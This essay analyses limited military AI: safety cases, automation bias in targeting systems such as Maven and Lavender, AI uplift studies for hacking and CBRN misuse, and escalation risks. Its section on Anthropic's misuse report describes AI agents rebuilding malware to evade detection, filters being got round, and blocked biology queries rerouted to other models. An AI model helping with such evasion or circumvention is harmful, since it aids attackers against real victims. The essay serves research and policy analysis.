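Protective programs work best for limits that engineers can state as numbers, such as a minimum altitude. Engineers can't state the difference between a soldier's minivan and a family's that way. Protective programs also depend on their sensors. MCAS was a protective program, and it pushed two aircraft towards the ground after a bad sensor reading.

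In a staged release, a developer starts with a few machines under close supervision and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This catches common faults while few machines are in use. But a fault that appears once in 10 million miles has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first million, and any machines added later with the same software will have the same fault. Staged release also works only if people stop when they get a warning. The 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash, and countries around the world grounded it only after a second crash.

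A safety case combines these methods in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a drone, the main claim might be that it will never attack outside a marked area. The developer would have to show that the drone can find its position when satellite navigation fails, that the software can't release the weapon outside the boundary, and that the drone stops its attack if it loses track of where it is. Reviewers can challenge each step separately without waiting for a million flights.

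Regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore combine tests with knowledge of how each part works and how it can fail.

Much less of that knowledge exists for neural networks, which learn their behavior from data. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to supply safety cases with numerical guarantees. In the strongest version, a program would use a model of how the world responds to the AI's actions to check mathematically that the AI meets a precise definition of safety. They compare this with the history of bridges, where about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4%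 per decade as engineers came to understand structures better.

The comparison is encouraging for narrow tasks such as keeping an aircraft above a minimum altitude. It is less encouraging for choosing targets, because the model of the world would have to account for an enemy who is deliberately trying to act in ways it leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define precisely enough for a mathematical proof.

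Even a thorough safety case can rest on a false assumption. Boeing's argument that MCAS was safe relied on pilots responding correctly if it malfunctioned. Indonesian investigators found that this assumption was consistent with industry guidelines and that MCAS's use of a single sensor met every certification requirement.

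## Can people supervise a machine that outperforms them at one task?

People can supervise such a machine fairly well by deciding in advance where and how it may act, but they are much worse at checking its decisions one at a time. A limited AI system needs a person because it lacks context. Software that recognizes trucks can't distinguish one carrying ammunition from one carrying bread. But if the software recognizes trucks faster or more accurately than the person does, the person may have no good way to tell when it is wrong.

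### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem long before modern AI, in a short paper about factories and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, two jobs that are harder than they look.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Emergencies demand more skill than normal work, because something unusual is going wrong. The operator also has to know what the machine is doing at that moment. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in seconds has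 no time for that.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The safety pilots on the X-62A were like those older operators, since they had learned to fly without AI.

Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

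The most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because an operator who can't process as many factors as quickly as the computer can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Her argument rests on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and it concerns industrial plants, which differ from weapons. Faults in a good plant are rare, but an officer reviewing targets may see a doubtful one every hour, which at least keeps the officer alert. Her point about judging a faster and better-informed machine applies to both plants and weapons.

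### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

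People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is plausible but small, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got only 53% of the aircraft right, when guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to take advice, so the experiment measured people's willingness to rely on a machine better than their ability to catch its errors.

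A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring that ability. It used the same task to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

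This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers, did the task three years later, and were better at it from the start, with 77% right in practice against 52%. The gap on the main task remained after adjusting for practice scores. Also, no lives depended on the answers.

Kahn and colleagues also measured aversion, the rejection of correct AI advice, but they probably overstate it. They report it in about 45% of trials in both groups, which would make it a much bigger problem than automation bias. The cadets received AI advice in 516 easy trials, and it should have been right in about 258 of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion, or 89% of those 258, which is hard to believe of people who were usually right on their own. The count probably includes cadets who had already given the correct answer and kept it.

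Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

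*g* = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means that an average team scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

Combining people with AI produced better results than people alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns.

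| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for military supervision, because armies want AI most where it outperforms their staff. Human-AI teams also did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as a person approving a target does. They did better when creating something, such as a text or image, but that gain could be chance (*g* = 0.19).

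Newer AI has not changed the main finding. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents search for studies of generative AI and update the results. Across 420 papers, human–AI teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

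The 2026 figures have an extra source of error because AI agents extracted the data and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the 2026 analysis covers almost entirely different studies from the 2024 one, so the agreement between them is good evidence. Neither analysis measured whether human reviewers prevent rare disasters, which is the usual reason for keeping them. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if the few errors they catch are the worst ones.

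### AI that recommends targets

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, brings data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports into one program. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and officers plan strikes in the same program. Air Force Times reported during the 2026 war with Iran that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites an official description from 2024 in which Maven also helps commanders approve strikes.

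The main gain is speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 staff. The larger staff presumably gave more people the chance to notice a mistake.

The US military's Maven software has been suggesting targets for years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which the software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found that harm to civilians in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in late 2017. The United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the rise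 is weak evidence against the software.

Reporting on Israel's Lavender system raised the question of how closely people check a machine's output. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

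The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the report that approvals took seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. No public record of the approvals settles the dispute. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people still made the important decision, but only once for thousands of targets.

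In 2026 the United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September, and that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

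On February 28, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that US investigators had found the US responsible.

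Accounts of the strike's cause differ in emphasis. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the later Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in a Pentagon review, who listed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's title overstates the officials' account. The review remains unpublished.

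In both accounts, the information was out of date. Newer satellite images showed that the school had gained its own walls and entrance, but a reviewer who saw only the old data would have had little reason to object, as Semafor notes. Such a reviewer could have spent an hour on the target and still approved it, because a second check helps only if it uses information that the first one lacked.

### How long does each decision get?

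Suppose a system produces 200 recommendations a day and one officer reviews them for eight hours without a break. Each gets

480 minutes / 200 = 2.4 minutes.

If the number rises tenfold, each gets about 14 seconds. The army would have to assign ten officers to keep the original 2.4 minutes.

| Recommendations per day | Time for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
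| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 7 |
| 342 (average targets struck per day in Iran) | 84 seconds | 11 |
| 2,000 | 14 seconds | 63 |
| 5,000 | 6 seconds | 157 |

The last row shows Maven's reported capacity. Rudaw relays a *Washington Post* report that the system could process 5,000 targets a day after it gained large language models, up from fewer than 100. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour day.

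The number of missed mistakes can grow faster than the workload. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, 200 a day include 10 bad ones. An officer who spends 2.4 minutes on each recommendation and catches 80% of the bad ones misses two. At 2,000 a day there are 100 bad ones, and an officer who has 14 seconds for each recommendation and catches only 20% of the bad ones misses 80. The catch rates are invented, but they show how ten times as many recommendations could lead to 40 times as many missed mistakes.

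These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because many people share the work and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed each strike. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts think human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. That is possible, but a high rate of strikes doesn't prove it.

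### What could make supervision work?

People can set limits on the area, the time and the kinds of target before the software starts, when nobody is rushing them. This divides the work between people and AI, and *AutoAnalysis* found that teams did better when each handled different parts of a task. The link may not be causal, though. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned the parts beforehand, and the gain in those was small enough to be due to chance. A bad limit also affects every decision made under it. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was heading for the kind of target its operators had chosen.

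**Alerts when sources disagree.** A second program could compare each recommendation with fresh satellite images or a list of schools, and send only the conflicts to a person. If it flagged 20 of 200 recommendations, the officer would have 24 minutes for each. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for the same reason, though she warned that too many flashing lights confuse people, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, but no results are public.

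Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work at a pace and by a method the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and worse pictures, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Slowing down does little harm when the target is a building, but it may be impossible when the target is an incoming missile.

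Trainees can practice handling the machine's rare failures in a simulator and take manual control often enough to stay skilled. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the study didn't test for one. Simulators can't include faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. She advised against adding fake failures to the real system, because operators would stop trusting it.

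Explanations from the AI are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, teams given explanations outperformed people working alone by a wider margin than teams without them, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not report that explanations helped teams match whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

### Does a person in the loop always make a weapon safer?

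The best argument that it does is simple. A person who can only veto an attack can't add one. Suppose a fraction *e* of the software's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer stops a fraction *c* of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a fraction *w* of the right ones. Without the reviewer, the error rate is *e*. With the reviewer, it is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*,

where the first part is mistaken attacks and the second is missed targets. The first part can only fall. The total can rise, which is what happened with the fake hotel reviews. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of good attacks, total errors go up even if the reviewer catches every bad one.

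But killing the wrong people is worse than missing a target. If it is ten times as bad, the same reviewer need only catch about half of the software's mistakes to be worth having. So a reviewer can be justified even when the software is much more accurate than the reviewer, as long as the reviewer catches a substantial share of its errors.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that nothing else changes when an army adds a reviewer. Commanders may use a system far more widely because a person signs off on each attack. If the reviewer halves the rate of mistaken attacks but the army launches ten times as many attacks, there will be five times as many mistaken attacks.

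People who can do more than veto also make mistakes. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 a Patriot crew made the opposite mistake when it accepted the system's wrong classification of a British Tornado and shot the aircraft down.

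For some defensive weapons, waiting for a person can itself lead to deaths, because a missile may arrive before anyone has understood the warning. Bainbridge's rule for industrial plants was that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, her rule was that nobody should build the plant.

Whether reviewers make systems like Maven safer depends partly on how often they reject a recommendation and how often they are right to do so. Neither the United States nor Israel has published those figures.

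## How far can limited AI help people to do serious harm?

Limited AI can already help a few people do harm that used to take a larger or more skilled team. The evidence is strongest for hacking, where nearly all the work happens on computers. It is weaker for conventional weapons and weakest for biological ones, because software can't supply materials or laboratory skill.

### How researchers measure uplift

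Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. A chatbot that explains something dangerous gives no uplift to a person who could have found the same explanation in a library. Researchers therefore usually test for uplift by giving one group the AI and another group only the internet. Experts then grade the results without knowing who had the AI.

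*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such tests, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The researchers asked 527 people with limited scientific training to play an attacker and write a plan involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only a search engine, and others wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the AI. The researchers counted uplift as "material" if the AI raised a score by at least 10% of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, in both new and revised plans.

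Only the radiological plans met that standard, and they no longer met it in a repeat test after the developers retrained the model and strengthened its filters. The biological plans improved least, even though experts rated the AI's instruction as expert-level in 19% of them. Good instructions evidently don't guarantee a better plan than someone could make with a search engine. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

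The answer also depends on what the AI is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. This is a sensible way to estimate how much danger one release adds, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing. Reflection's trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

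### Why one missing skill matters

An AI system can be poor at most tasks and still matter if it supplies the one thing an attacker lacked. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a group has a 90% chance of managing each of four steps but only a 5% chance of managing the fifth. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is

0.9^4 × 0.05 = 3.3%.

An AI that raises the chance of success at the fifth step to 50% raises the overall chance tenfold, to 33%, even if it doesn't help with the other four steps.

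A group that lacks two skills gets the same tenfold increase from the AI but remains unlikely to succeed. If it has a 90% chance at each of three steps and a 5% chance at each of the other two, its overall chance is 0.9^3 × 0.05^2 = 0.18%, and AI help with one of the weak steps raises that to only 1.8%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same system may matter much more to a rocket workshop than to a lone beginner.

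### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Much of the public evidence about real misuse comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, the misuse involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest.

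That is poor evidence that the strongest models are safe, but better evidence that a model doesn't have to be the best available to be useful to a criminal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, so the public could have used Fable for less than a third of the period.

Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it has reasons to make its models look powerful and its safeguards look effective. It can report only the misuse it detects on its own platform. It also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is.

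### Hacking

Anthropic judges how much AI helps hackers by the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. AI agents did nearly all the work when criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations' accounts in about 34 hours.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The group also stole a development kit for a drone's vision system. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations and had AI look for unknown software flaws around the clock. A French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

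In these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic believes that similar campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This judgment is plausible but untested, because there was no comparison group of hackers working without AI.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* goes further and says AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the same cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which fits most of the evidence better. Stealing passwords and demanding ransoms are old crimes, and AI let fewer people commit them faster. But some of the attacks were new, since the activist also used an undocumented flaw and the Chinese-speaking group found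 more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

### Weapons software

The report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons.

| Country | What the users worked on | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch that appears to have failed |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
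| China | A control system for an anti-torpedo weapon | A proposal of more than 200 pages and some software |
| China | Software for jamming and attacking air defenses | Twelve versions, the later ones with targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying restricted goods through other countries | Tender documents, requests for quotes and supplier searches |
| China | Public information on microwave weapons | Briefings meant for senior officials |

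The Russian drone developers were probably freelancers, not a state organization. They designed the swarm so that its software could choose targets, including people, and set off the explosive without human involvement. Anthropic does not report that any of these drones flew. The developers would still have to solve problems that trouble professionals, such as telling soldiers from civilians.

The Yemen case fits the pattern of AI supplying a missing skill. The group already had rockets and engineering experience, and used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code and another reviewing it. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests, but not all. The launch failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. The failure suggests that the group still lacked something, possibly good software.

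Banning the group had a limited effect, because it had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

### Biology cases

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to judge because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. All five involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

In the first case, a filter blocked help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. The research was to take place at a military institute. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company didn't know whether it was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web. The service that had passed on the request later began sending blocked biology questions to other companies' models, so one company's refusal may only send the question to another company's model.

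In the second case, filters limited a bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave mainly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins that could also become medicines. The filters let most of that work through because they are designed to stop novices from making known weapons.

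Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls, but does not claim that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. The cases support this caution, since they are good evidence that scientists want Claude's help but only weak evidence of how much it helps them in a laboratory.

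### What happens in a laboratory

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The AI working alone often did better than the novices using it, so they weren't getting the most out of it.

Practical work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus. One group could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of its 77 members completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

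(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.

With only nine successes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't show that AI made no difference. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach that stage. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated a gain of about 1.4 times, which could also be chance. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

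This was hard to predict from test scores. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that even if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

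The trial's models are now more than a year old, so it may understate what AI can do for a novice today. But it also gave everyone a stocked laboratory, so it may overstate how much AI would help an attacker, who would have to find the materials and set up the equipment. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and calls for new trials that test experts.

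Experts may gain more than novices because they can catch the AI's mistakes. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 reported in September 2026, biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. One chemistry expert gave it zero. Anthropic found that the model sometimes guessed at figures or got scale badly wrong, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors.

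### Specialized biological models

Some narrow AI models work with proteins or genes instead of ordinary language. They can be better than any chatbot at a single step of biological design, though they can't hold a conversation or plan an attack. Researchers had a drug-discovery model list toxic molecules, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates within hours. Turning a candidate into a weapon would still take much more work, since somebody has to make and test it.

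*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains why the safeguards used for chatbots work poorly for models that take only a biological sequence as input. A chatbot can learn to refuse a request that sounds malicious, but a sequence model receives no information about the user's intent, so it can't refuse on that basis. The protection has to come from outside the model, through checks on who may use it and what they do with the results.

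Those checks are impossible to enforce once anyone can download the model. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools it rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Openness also lets scientists with little money use these models to develop medicines, and closing all of them would make that work harder.

Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then showed that it worked. They conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that the need for practical skill remains a substantial barrier, though they also cite a critic who thinks this barrier is overstated. Automated laboratories could lower the barrier. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that laboratory automation was advancing but had not yet been as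 transformative as some people expected.

Companies that make DNA to order are another barrier, because they can check customers and orders, and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers showed that DNA for AI-designed proteins could get past some of these checks. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and the updated checks detected such designs much better.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

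Software is the best place to look for an answer, because attackers and defenders use the same tools to find flaws. Anthropic argues that attackers with AI agents like the Russian-linked group's can, at least in theory, evade new security detections faster than defenders can produce them. The number of flaws found doesn't show which side gains more. If people recorded 50,000 software flaws in one year and, with the help of AI, 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploited 1% of them in both years, the numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws would both double.

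Even though the share would stay steady, the number of exploited flaws would double, from 500 to 1,000. That number could later rise further, because attackers would have had less time to use the newer flaws.

But a flaw usually enters the records because somebody reported it, often so that the software's maker could fix it. Much of the increase in this example could therefore come from defenders finding flaws that had been there for years. If AI had mainly helped attackers, the share of flaws that attackers exploited would probably have gone up.

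Defenders benefit only when somebody fixes the flaws that AI finds. If an AI system reports 5,000 flaws and the software's maintainers repair 200 of them, 96% are still open. AI can make flaws much easier to find, but maintainers still have to write, test and distribute the repairs. Until they do, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws.

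## Does limited military AI make wars more likely to start or spread?

Limited military AI probably makes armed clashes more frequent and gives leaders less time to contain them, but nobody has shown that it has started a war. It can also make escalation less likely, since a government can forgive the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a pilot, and a second sensor can expose a false alarm. Most of the evidence comes from a stock-market crash, a few military incidents and simulations in which language models play national leaders, so any answer is tentative.

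### Speed

In a "flash war", automated systems on two sides would react to each other faster than people could intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes.

According to the official report by the staff of two US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but they soon began selling too.

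Trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day. A program set to sell a fixed share of trading volume will then try to sell nearly eight times as fast, even if much of that volume is other programs passing the same contracts around.

By 2:45 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and was nearly back to normal by 3:08. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

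Armies could build the same kind of loop. Suppose each side automatically answers an attack with one *k* times as large. The *n*th reply is then *k*^*n* times as large as the first attack. The tenth reply is about six times as large as the first attack if *k* is 1.2, and about a tenth as large if *k* is 0.8.

If the sides exchange one reply a day, leaders have ten days to telephone each other before the tenth reply, but at one a minute they have only ten minutes. Speed therefore makes an aggressive rule much more dangerous, though it also ends a clash sooner if both sides' rules are restrained. Restraint on one side may not be enough to stop escalation. If one side answers each attack with 1.5 times its force and the other with 0.8 times, every full round makes the fighting 1.2 times as intense, and neither side can see the other's rule.

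The comparison with the market is weakest in how the crash ended, because the exchange could stop every trader at once and nobody has that power over two armies. Missile strikes also can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash.

In other ways, a flash war is less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs have permission to act all day, while most weapons do nothing until someone puts them in position and allows them to fire. Drones also take minutes or hours to reach a target, and their supply is limited. A flash war is most plausible where automated systems have standing permission to respond, as some warship defenses do. There is no public record of one so far. An army could copy the exchange's safeguard by limiting how many times its systems can respond before a person has to approve more, though people would need longer than five seconds to decide.

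### Cost

Uncrewed weapons let a government use force without risking its own people, which makes force more tempting. But they also let the other side respond by destroying the weapon without killing a crew, so the government has no deaths to avenge.

When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, the absence of a pilot seems to have made the attack more likely and a war less likely. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane nearby. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it would have killed about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

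The overall effect depends on how many more clashes there are. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes a year between crewed forces, each with a 2% chance of leading to war. The chance of war that year is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%.

If drones halve the danger of each clash but make clashes four times as common, the chance rises to

1 − 0.99^40 = 33%.

With only twice as many clashes, it would stay at about 18%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

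There is better evidence that cheap drones can spread a war that has already begun. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* cites about 580 Ukrainian air and drone strikes in Russia in 2023 and 7,244 in 2024. Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian ships also led to a halt in shipping in the Sea of Azov.

### Misreading

A government hit by an autonomous weapon may not know whether someone ordered the attack, the software chose the wrong target, or jamming sent the weapon off course. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some down. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia denied planning to hit targets in Poland, and its ally Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course.

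Investigators can sometimes answer such a question by reading the code in the wreckage, as they did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. But that takes time, and a government may have to respond within hours.

Uncertainty can also help keep the peace, because a government that doesn't want a war can accept the explanation that a machine failed. Poland asked its allies for consultations and did not strike back. But a state can also test its neighbor's defenses and blame the software. If that happens often, governments will stop believing the explanation even when it is true.

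### The Petrov false alarm

The best-known case of a person overruling a military warning system happened shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked satellite warnings of a nuclear attack. The system reported one missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*) think the satellite detected sunlight. Its engineers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most stray light. That night, close to the equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The reflections looked like hot gas from rockets.

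Petrov had about ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, but the system showed only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. Petrov, who helped maintain the system's software, reported the alert as a false alarm.

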